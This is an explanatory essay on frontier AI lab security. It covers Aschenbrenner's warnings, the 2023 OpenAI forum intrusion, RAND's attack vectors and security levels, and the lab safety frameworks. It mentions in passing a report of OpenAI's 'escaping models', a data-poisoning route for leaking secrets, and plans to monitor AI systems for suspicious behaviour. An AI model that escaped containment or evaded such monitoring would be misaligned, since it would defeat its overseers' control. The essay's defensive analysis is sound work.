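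The time it takes others to catch up can't settle which of these explanations is right. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A lag that short is consistent with spying, but also with rivals who read papers, copy outputs and do good research of their own. Nor do Mertens and colleagues find signs that DeepSeek had an extraordinary secret. They estimate that it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft, whose models were often small. (This is an average over DeepSeek's models and covers only the first weeks after R1.)

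Nobody has shown that the leak Aschenbrenner predicted took place, and his view that China would probably need one to keep up looks weaker than it did in 2024. The labs may still have been insecure, since a state could have stolen a great deal from them without the theft being the main reason for DeepSeek's success.

### Does the argument feed the race?

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the world he claims to describe. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that states in the twentieth century failed to deal with threats to all of humanity because they treated them as threats to the nation. If American officials believe that superintelligence will decide the next war, they will want to get it first. Chinese officials will see this and conclude that they must hurry too.

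Aschenbrenner would presumably answer that governments will notice AGI whatever he writes, and that it's better for them to prepare early. Better security could slow a race, because a country gains less from a rival's research if it can't steal it. But he also says the "saving grace" for American labs is that Chinese leaders don't yet take AGI seriously enough to put their greatest efforts into stealing the labs' secrets. If so, a widely read essay calling these secrets the most important in the United States could bring those efforts forward. Nobody has shown that it did, and DeepSeek's success and American export controls gave Beijing more direct reasons to pay attention.

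Kannegieter (2024) made a related objection in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. He thought that leaders who believed they had only three years to win an existential contest could justify almost anything, and compared this with the red scares and the domino theory of the Cold War. He considered AGI by 2027 unlikely, arguing that language models couldn't reason, invented facts and might run out of good training data. He also cited a survey in which AI researchers predicted that the chance of automating work such as AI research would not reach 50% until 2060.

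Some of his evidence is now out of date. He pointed out that the best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, while people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version. This undermines his claim that ARC showed models couldn't reason, but a high score on puzzles isn't AGI, and we don't yet know whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027.

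His point about policy doesn't depend on ARC. If AGI is ten years away, there is time to build defences gradually, and a rushed merger of the labs makes much less sense. Basic security is worth having on either timeline, since defences take years to build and today's models are already worth stealing. The most drastic measures make sense only if Aschenbrenner's dates are roughly right.

### What secrecy costs

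Kannegieter also warned that nationalising labs or restricting foreign researchers could stifle the collaboration needed to solve AI's hardest problems. American security clearances normally go only to citizens, so a lab that required them for all research would have to bar much of its foreign staff from that work. Some of them would probably take their expertise to other countries, one of the leaks the policy is meant to prevent. Aschenbrenner's narrower proposal, to vet only the dozens of people who need the details of a breakthrough, would do less damage but is hard to reconcile with his later demand that all researchers work in secure rooms.

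*Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that security strong enough to stop state attackers would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". Outside researchers would find it harder to check a lab's claims, and safety teams at different labs would find it harder to learn from each other.

Aschenbrenner replies that secrecy is worth some delay. A 10% slowdown may hurt one lab competing with others, but if every lab in the country accepts it, American research still moves at 90% of its former speed. He argues that this is better than losing the whole advantage because China steals everything.

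His own estimate of the rate of progress shows why he finds this convincing. Over two years, a lab at full speed learns to get 10 times as much out of the same chips. A lab that is 10% slower gets about 7.9 times as much, and one that is 50% slower about 3.2 times. If China would otherwise get everything immediately, even the slowest lab ends up with a bigger lead over China than the full-speed lab would. But he is comparing perfect security with total theft. If China would have stolen only part of the work, and could discover some of the rest for itself, a 50% slowdown might reduce the United States' lead more than theft would.

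*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours strong protection for algorithmic secrets and says the problem is probably more neglected than the security of weights, but it still lists the drawbacks of such protection as an open question. It also suggests studying legal precedents such as the Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the US government keep some patent applications secret.

### Washington and the investment fund

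Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised the essays for a general audience within three weeks of their publication and repeated the forecast about leaks to China.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which gives Congress non-binding advice, recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the commission's report that year, warned that China's rapid technological progress could threaten American economic and military leadership.

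In spring 2025 the consultancy Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project*, which examines how the government could set up and secure such a project, and how it could fail. Gladstone's researchers spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former government hackers, special forces operators and people at the leading labs. They wrote that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with Aschenbrenner's essays.

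This is good evidence that he popularised the idea, but not that he caused the commission's recommendation. The commission had its own reasons to worry about Chinese technology, and the Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison for Americans who want the government to build something quickly. The commission's proposal also emphasised getting to AGI first, whereas he argued that winning the race would be pointless if China could steal the result.

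The labs have also argued for an American lead. In a later paper about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, so its support doesn't independently confirm Aschenbrenner's argument.

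He also had a financial interest. He launched an investment fund of the same name alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In his biography for a talk that September, he described it as an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). Goldman reported in 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

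The fund gives him a reason to convince investors that AI will soon become enormously valuable, so the conflict of interest bears mostly on the first premise. It's less clear that the fund benefits from his claims about security, since a government takeover of the labs could hurt some AI investments and help others. By his account, he raised the problem inside OpenAI in 2023, before he had a fund to promote. He may well have started the fund because he believed his forecast. Profits would support his prediction about spending on AI, but they wouldn't show whether China stole the labs' secrets.

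## The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI and its disclosure in July 2024

Aschenbrenner had warned in Situational Awareness that AI labs were letting their methods leak, but he could not cite a public case of someone breaking into a frontier lab and taking them. On 4 July 2024, a month after the essays came out, the New York Times reported such a case at OpenAI. The break-in had happened more than a year earlier, and OpenAI believed the intruder had no connection to any government.

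### What the Times reported

According to the article, which The Star reprinted in Malaysia, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The intruder took details about the design of the company's AI from an online forum where employees discussed their latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023. They did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, and the story stayed out of the press for about fifteen months.

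The Times relied on two people who knew about the incident and asked for anonymity because they were discussing sensitive company information. The newspaper also told readers that it was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Other outlets soon repeated the story, but their coverage didn't make the intrusion any better documented. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), for example, credited everything to the Times. Some retellings also went further than the original. Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach "led" Aschenbrenner to send the board his memo, whereas the Times had said only that he sent it afterwards.

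OpenAI confirmed on the record that there was an incident and said it had told its board. Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents* has a longer version of spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois's statement than The Star does. In it, she disputes what Aschenbrenner had said about the incident, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined". If she is right about the date, there is even more reason to doubt that this incident prompted his memo.

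The article doesn't identify the intruder or explain how the breach happened, how long the intruder had access or how OpenAI noticed. It is also vague about what was taken, since "details" about a design could mean anything from a passing remark to complete instructions for training a model. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* called the breach "relatively insignificant", but only on the assumption that it was no worse than OpenAI had told its staff. The two sources who said the intruder never reached the models may also have been repeating what the company told them.

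### OpenAI's reasons for keeping quiet

The sources said executives decided against a public announcement because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. This is a good reason not to warn customers, since they could have done nothing to protect themselves from the theft of a training method. But, leaving aside what the law required, customers and partners were not the only outsiders with an interest in the matter. OpenAI says its mission is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and people who have never used its products could suffer if a thief misused its technology.

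Other labs also had an interest in learning about the intrusion, because their researchers discuss work online too. If they had known how the intruder got in, they could have checked their own systems for the same weakness. OpenAI may have warned them privately, but the Times did not report any such warning.

The executives also did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. A company's logs may show where an intruder connected from, which accounts and tools he used, and what he searched for. Sometimes an intruder also contacts the company to boast or demand money. Such evidence can make a lone hacker the most likely explanation, but it can rarely rule out a state. An intelligence service can connect through other people's computers, use the same tools as criminals, or pay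 a private individual to carry out the intrusion.

The FBI could have helped test the belief, since it can compare an intrusion with others it is investigating and obtain records from internet companies. OpenAI may have had conclusive evidence of its own, such as a confession, but Bourgeois mentioned none in the remarks the press quoted.

Even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, he could still have sold what he stole. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in their RAND report on algorithmic insights that a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to use a method might pass it on to someone who has them. To be confident that no foreign government would benefit, OpenAI would have had to know where the material went as well as who took it.

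The explanation also reflects badly on OpenAI's defences. A successful attack by a state would have had more alarming consequences, but it would have been easier to excuse. If one person acting alone could read the forum, an intelligence service probably could have too, perhaps without anyone noticing.

OpenAI's silence also made it harder for outsiders to judge its promises. In July 2023, three months after the staff meeting, the company signed the White House commitments, which included protecting unreleased model weights. Someone who knew about the forum intrusion might well have asked why the commitments didn't cover algorithmic secrets.

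### What a stolen discussion is worth

In a report published on 20 July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what makes a secret easy to steal and worth stealing, though they don't put a price on particular secrets. A secret is easier to steal if it is simple, if many employees need it, if they have written it down somewhere accessible, or if outsiders can work it out from the product. It is worth more if it improves many kinds of model and if rivals are unlikely to discover it themselves soon.

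An internal forum does badly on most of these counts. Researchers use it to explain ideas to each other briefly and clearly, and those explanations would also be useful to a thief. They may discuss failures as well as successes. In sorting their experts' remarks, the RAND researchers noted "the importance of knowing what does not work", and a rival who learns of a failed experiment can save the chips and months needed to repeat it. Companies seldom publish failures, so the forum may be the only place to learn about them.

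The material is also easier to steal because it is small. At the example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a terabyte of weights would take centuries, but copying a thousand pages of plain text (roughly 3 kilobytes a page) would take seven and a half hours. Output limits that make it nearly impossible to steal a model therefore do almost nothing to protect a discussion about how to build one.

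However, such secrets lose value over time. If the computing power needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, it fell to less than a quarter in the roughly 17 months between the intrusion and the Times article (2 to the power 17/8 is about 4.4). Much of what the intruder read would have been most useful in the first few months and was probably out of date by the time the public heard about it.

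### Forty-four ways to learn a secret

RAND's 2026 report lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. Thirty-eight come from the study of weights. The researchers added six that matter more for secrets a person can see, hear or remember:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation
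- learning them from a former employee
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks them.

RAND cites a 2016 experiment on shoulder surfing in which testers tried to read sensitive information off screens and desks at 46 companies. They succeeded in 91% of their attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

The experts thought that even amateurs could carry out several of the 44 attacks. These included using passwords that employees had left exposed, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, tampering with widely used software packages and getting information from former employees. Such attacks require little skill because they mostly succeed through employees' mistakes or a lack of proper procedures. States can use the same methods, so if the OpenAI intruder got in with a stolen password, that would be very little evidence of who he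 was.

The ratings come from 20 experts, ten of whom met in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. According to the report's methods chapter, the experts marked each attack as feasible or not, and RAND converted the totals into a five-point score. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack could work, but not necessarily that it was likely to. The group had plenty of security expertise, but only one participant had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, even though the defences would mostly restrict AI researchers.

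### What RAND would ask of an internal forum

To protect such secrets, RAND mainly recommends compartmentalisation, so that an attacker who gets into one account or recruits one employee learns only part of what the lab knows. The report defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), one for each of RAND's five grades of attacker. Each level adds measures to those of the level below it and to the corresponding protections for model weights.

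The researchers illustrate this with an invented company called FrontierOrg. One team there has a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | How Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her account can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None in particular | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
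| ISL1 | Amateurs | She reads the recipe in the other team's files | Every team's files |
| ISL2 | Individual professional hackers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | Her own team's files and the summary |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A researcher with access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, though unusual requests to other teams set off an alert |
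| ISL4 | Most state operations | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a unique marker | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Staff carry a checked summary on a storage device between separate buildings, and she never learns who wrote it | Only her own team's area, which has no network link to the other |

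The first row looks a lot like OpenAI's forum as the Times described it, although the article doesn't state how many employees could read the forum or how much detail they posted. ISL1 would have required systems that detect intrusions, but it wouldn't have limited what a thief could read with a stolen account. The big change is at ISL2, where a company stops sharing technical details with everyone and trains its staff to expect attempts to obtain them.

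If OpenAI was right that the intruder was a private individual, basic security measures should have been enough to limit the damage. Such an attacker would normally fall into one of RAND's two lowest grades, and RAND calls the measures against those grades "security hygiene" that most organisations could introduce quickly. However, RAND made this judgement in 2026. In early 2023, a young research company may have seen a widely shared forum as a strength, and RAND writes that open sharing is still common at many organisations.

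At ISL3 the company would label sensitive documents and use software to look for unusual behaviour, such as an account suddenly reading far more than it normally does. At ISL4 it would also plant "canary traps", slightly different versions of a document for different readers. If one version turns up elsewhere, the company knows which copy leaked. With traps in the forum, OpenAI might have found out whether its designs were circulating, but not if the buyer kept them private.

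A lab's discussions can also leak through the firms that supply its chat and document software, which hold copies of what employees write. An internal AI assistant is another risk, because it may be able to search files that its user isn't allowed to open. Splitting a forum into private channels achieves little if the assistant uses all of them to answer any employee's questions.

### The cost to researchers

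In RAND's example, Dr Chen gets what she needs at every level. But from ISL2 upwards, she gets an answer only to the question she thought to ask. If she had read the whole recipe, she might have spotted a mistake, or an idea that her own team could use. The example assumes that someone on the other team knows what will be useful to her, which is often not true in research.

RAND expects ISL1 and ISL2 to cause little trouble and ISL3 to be noticeable. At ISL3, researchers can't use their own devices for AI research, and security staff randomly check their desks and computers. At ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive secrets must report relationships that might expose them to pressure. They need permission for some foreign travel and can work remotely only from approved offices. The company reviews what they publish, may search their bags when they leave a secure area, and monitors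 their communications for signs of disloyalty. At ISL5, they can discuss their work only inside approved areas and might have to live on site.

ISL5 also restricts the most sensitive secrets to people whom a single country has cleared, such as American citizens and residents with the right clearance. RAND says this might need the government's help. In 2024 the Times noted that federal and California law barred OpenAI from turning people away because of their nationality. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and added, "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out."

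RAND's experts argued most about measures that would hurt productivity. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they disagreed about when a secret is valuable enough to justify strict security. Experts from intelligence work tended to think that shielded rooms and soundproofing were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. RAND leaves these decisions to the labs and takes no position on which insights they should keep secret.

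### What OpenAI said about its security in 2024

OpenAI had been writing publicly about security for two months when the Times article came out. On 3 May 2024, its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed six measures to complement existing defences. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* noted that the company was particularly concerned with model weights.

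On 5 June, the day after Aschenbrenner's interview, OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described the defences of the supercomputers on which the company trains models. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported that researchers got access only to what they needed and only for a limited time. To protect unreleased weights, OpenAI required several people to approve access and restricted the traffic that could leave the network. RAND had recommended similar measures the week before. The measures are sensible, but the 2023 intruder reportedly never reached the kind of system they protect.

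OpenAI also claimed to protect its methods. A 2024 list of ten safety practices, which the investing site Moomoo reposted as *OpenAI unveils top 10 security measures after core security team disbanded*, includes need-to-know access to valuable algorithmic secrets, the principle behind ISL2. The list doesn't show whether OpenAI adopted this practice because of the intrusion, or whether the practice covered employees' everyday discussions.

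The company also changed who oversaw security. It formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and in June Paul Nakasone joined both the board and the committee. Nakasone, a retired general, had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until that February. These changes came before the Times article, so they can't have been a response to its publication, but OpenAI's executives had known about the intrusion for over a year.

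Knight told the Times that OpenAI had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT", which came out in November 2022, a few months before the intrusion. If so, those years of investment hadn't been enough to keep the intruder out of the forum.

### How much harm could the theft have done?

The Times also wrote that there was little evidence that AI at the time was a significant risk to national security, and that studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found it was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. When the newspaper asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, in June 2024 whether her company's latest technology could be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands, she said, "Our answer is, 'No, probably not.'"

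Anthropic usually stresses the dangers of AI more than its competitors do, which makes her answer more convincing. Her answer also supports OpenAI's case. If Anthropic's newest technology in mid-2024 wasn't very dangerous in the wrong hands, OpenAI's designs from early 2023 probably weren't either. In that case, the executives may have been right that the theft posed little immediate threat, even if they were too sure about the thief.

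Amodei was less certain about the longer term, saying that stolen technology might "accelerate something for a bad actor down the road" but calling this "really speculative". Her reassurance was also about the technology of 2024, and several developers have since applied stronger safeguards to newer models. The Times also quoted Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, who thought that even unlikely disasters deserved serious attention if they would be bad enough.

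The theft therefore matters most as a warning about what the next intruder might read. OpenAI says it "addressed" the incident, but outsiders cannot judge whether the repair was adequate without knowing how the intruder got in.

### Five senators write to OpenAI

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other senators sent Sam Altman a letter with twelve numbered questions (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Most were about safety testing, exit agreements and whistleblowers. Citing the Times article, the senators also asked what OpenAI was doing to stop "malicious actors or foreign adversaries" from stealing its models, research or intellectual property. They also asked whether any employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, as Aschenbrenner said he had. The senators had a particular reason to ask because OpenAI was working with national security agencies on tools to protect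 critical infrastructure.

They gave the company until 13 August to reply, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, did so on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) quotes his assurance that OpenAI was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", and reports that employees had ways to raise concerns. Kwon also cited the new Safety and Security Committee, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, but the committee was still reviewing the company's processes and policies.

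Altman added on social media that OpenAI was negotiating an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, early access to its next major model. Such access lets officials test what the model can do, but not whether someone could break into the company's network and steal it.

The senators had also asked for documents showing how OpenAI would keep the promises it made to the White House in 2023. In its *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), published in February, OpenAI wrote that it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". As further evidence, it cited its June 2024 description of how it protects its research supercomputers.

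## What safety researchers and labs did about security, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI didn't say in its February 2025 update which attackers its "significant investments" were meant to stop. RAND had given labs a way to specify this, and by 2026 both Google DeepMind and Anthropic were using it. Aschenbrenner's essays and the intrusion at OpenAI influenced what the labs wrote much less than RAND's work did.

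### Who cites RAND

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. RAND's final report came out 13 days later and the essays 18 days later, so neither could have prompted the framework. The framework already compared its security levels with RAND's, which the company presumably knew from RAND's earlier work.

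Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses RAND's numbers directly and cites the RAND report by page. A footnote lists documents that informed the framework, including a British government paper, other labs' policies and material from METR, the nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The footnote doesn't list the essays or mention the intrusion.

Anthropic's current policy also refers to RAND's levels. The security appendix of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, instead names general standards for company and government computing, such as ISO 27001 and FedRAMP. So OpenAI, which had the intrusion and which Aschenbrenner accused of poor security, is the only one of the three labs that doesn't say which of RAND's attackers it aims to stop.

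Protecting model weights has become a normal part of AI companies' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds it in 11 of them, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. But the White House commitments and the first safety frameworks already covered weight security in 2023, so the events of 2024 can't be the only reason.

Safety researchers cite the essays when they argue about security online, for instance to support the claim that labs are far from able to keep out state attackers. The documents show that much of the vocabulary came from RAND and that researchers drew on the essays in debate. They don't show how much more any lab spent on security because of RAND's work or the essays.

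### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

In 2023 Anthropic promised stronger protection for the weights of any model that reached its AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. It first applied this protection on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it hadn't established that the model needed ASL-3 but couldn't rule it out.

AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the threshold as a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

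The new measures included two-party approval for access to the weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. RAND had recommended both. But Anthropic had publicly called for two-party control in July 2023, so RAND can't have been the source of that idea.

The ASL-3 standard was meant to protect against non-state attackers, such as criminal gangs and corporate spies. It excluded states that specifically targeted Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. Eight days before the standard was activated, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect and narrowed it further by also excluding "sophisticated insiders". These were people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who could request more access.

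Those are the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a lab could meet Anthropic's revised standard and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic may have decided that it had promised more than it could deliver. But it relaxed the requirement eight days before it had to meet it, so outsiders will naturally wonder whether it could have met the original.

### The 2026 rewrite

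Anthropic replaced its earlier scaling policy in February 2026. The announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the earlier policy as a set of "if-then" commitments: if a model passed a certain capability level, Anthropic should introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft of the model's weights. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

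*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that RAND's SL4 is now one of the industry-wide recommendations, and that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but didn't lower any of its existing protections. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keeps a conditional version of the pause. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

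Anthropic's main argument is about competition: if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. When it announced the change, Anthropic also cited RAND's finding that the strongest protection against states is "currently not possible". But RAND wrote this about SL5, and Anthropic recommends roughly SL4. The finding therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic won't commit to SL4 on its own, so its justification depends mostly on the argument about competition.

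Anthropic has some plans of its own for models that can automate AI research. It intends to fund "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious and perhaps unconventional projects to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It also wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It will publish its safety goals in a roadmap and grade its own progress, but it says the goals are not hard commitments.

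### What the three frameworks require

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Small groups, well-resourced teams, top-tier states and malicious insiders, depending on the model | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups for misuse; stronger attackers for models that speed up AI research | "External and internal adversaries", with no grades |
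| RAND level | Roughly SL4 for the more dangerous models, but only as an industry recommendation | SL2 plus extra measures for misuse; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | None in the security appendix |
| Allowance for rivals | Doesn't promise to follow the industry recommendations alone | May accept weaker security if it matches that of similar models | May reduce safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, but must announce this and stay stricter than the rival |

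Google DeepMind explains its choices most fully. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level consists of RAND's SL2 plus measures such as insider-risk teams, background checks and searches of training data for tampering. The company doesn't recommend stronger security for models that could help with weapons because the people they would help most have low to medium resources and probably couldn't steal them.

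This reasoning works if the thief is also the user. A terrorist group that couldn't break into Google might still get the weights from a more capable thief, or from a disgruntled employee who posted them online. LLaMA's weights were also posted online, though they leaked from outside the company. DeepMind's extra measures against insiders help more against an employee leak than against a state that steals a model and then loses control of it.

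DeepMind accepts that states might want a model that could help with cyberattacks, but thinks defenders could respond by automating their own work. It therefore judges that higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. It recommends SL3 once a model has helped to speed up AI progress substantially, and SL4 if a model can do the work of any of DeepMind's AI research teams at a similar cost. Someone who stole such a model and had enough computing power could use it to build a better one.

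DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not the detailed benchmarks. This is a fair use of the study, because RAND said its benchmarks weren't a compliance standard. But DeepMind might protect a model at "SL3" without, for example, applying RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy the weights.

Anthropic's recommendation is stricter about insiders. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to stop malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, from using those models to cause a catastrophe. It also wants the models protected from thieves backed by top-tier states, which it says would probably mean security roughly in line with SL4. But RAND wrote SL5 for the operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for such an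 operation.

OpenAI lists sensible controls for models with "High" capability, including layers of defence, strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical systems, and independent audits. But it doesn't say how capable an attacker these controls should stop. At the next level, "Critical", models need safeguards during development as well as before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that OpenAI hadn't yet specified those safeguards.

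OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the same month that the company was still rewriting the framework. Astra may therefore have reached the Critical level before OpenAI had finished deciding what that level required.

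The security levels that Anthropic and DeepMind recommend are meant to protect model weights from theft or tampering. Neither company sets a comparable level for algorithmic secrets. The 2023 intruder reportedly read such secrets, and Aschenbrenner thought labs had to protect them first.

### Can one lab's security make a difference?

All three companies allow for competitors that protect their models less well. To see why, suppose five labs have equally dangerous models, and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights to a thief who needs only one of the models. If these risks are independent, the probability that the thief succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If one lab reduces its own risk to 5%, that probability falls only to about 77%. If all five do the same, it falls to about 23%.

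The argument fails if only one lab has the dangerous model, because in the example that lab's own efforts reduce the total risk from 30% to 5%. The leading lab therefore has a weaker excuse for waiting than a lab in the middle of the pack. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay applies when a lab is ahead in this way, but a lab rarely knows for certain how far ahead it is.

A policy of matching rivals can also keep labs from improving their security, because if every lab accepts its competitors' level, none has to improve first. OpenAI's rule is better on this point because it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival whose weaker safeguards it cites.

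### How secure are the labs?

The best-known public estimate of frontier labs' security levels comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a project to develop SL5 security for AI labs. In *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI posted on 30 May 2025, she guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the labs didn't publish such information.

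Her estimate is now a year and a half old, and it is one person's impression rather than the result of an inspection. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 does not allow weights on laptops, so any lab that allowed this for a frontier model had not fully met SL2.

Journalists have been harsher. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, from July 2026, called AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly", though only in passing. Outsiders still can't look up which of RAND's levels a lab has reached. The Risk Reports that Anthropic has promised every three to six months are supposed to cover security, but they require outside review only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the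 Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one. A review requested by the Trust may stay private.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed more than usual about its security. While developing Astra, it had begun to strengthen the protection and encryption of its weights. It had also reduced the permanent access rights of employees and systems and removed shared services that might be vulnerable, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It kept a significant number of workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

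This is better evidence than a general assurance, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own shortcomings. Much of OpenAI's research infrastructure evidently didn't meet the standard that the company now thought necessary. But that standard was new and partly concerned containing AI models, so we can't tell from the announcement whether OpenAI was at SL2, SL3 or somewhere in between.

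### The SL5 Task Force

Thiergart's project, the SL5 Task Force, is named after the RAND level that no lab could reach in 2024. She leads it with Phil Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In May 2025 the task force had about 40 people from across the industry. It aimed to give American labs the option of deploying SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028.

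The group can only offer labs an "option", since it can't make them use what it develops. It tries to solve the technical and organisational problems early, so that any lab that decides it needs SL5 doesn't have to start from nothing. *America's Superintelligence Project* and Aschenbrenner's essays had both assumed a large role for government. Thiergart agreed that SL5 would require the labs, the cloud companies and the government to work together, but she thought the government's usual methods wouldn't fit.

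She gave several reasons. Much of the labs' technical staff comes from abroad, and American security clearances take too long. Strict compartmentalisation like that used in secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much. Moving the best engineers to a remote site in the desert would be extremely hard because none of them want to live there. The industry also doesn't have time to bring its whole supply chain to the United States, so it needs other controls to make up for suppliers it can't fully trust.

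She prefers making the systems radically simpler. Each program, device and connection gives attackers another place to look for flaws, and AI training software contains a great many. But a lab can't just write its own replacements for everything, because new internal tools have fewer users than popular public ones, and so fewer people to find and report their flaws.

The Task Force has since done research and built prototypes to help turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a recruiting post for people who want to work on the problem. The post also points to a set of "SL5 Novel Recommendations" as a source of further research projects. This is progress from RAND's list of unsolved problems, but it is still far from a working SL5 data centre. In 2025 Thiergart didn't know whether a lab could serve customers at SL5, and she thought the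 effort was about three years late.

### What security costs safety research

Many safety researchers favour strong security even though it could make their own work harder. They often have to experiment on the most capable models, for example to test whether a new training method works or whether a monitoring system catches misbehaviour. Under strict security, they might have to wait for approval before each experiment, or might be unable to take large results out of a protected system because the results might contain information about the weights.

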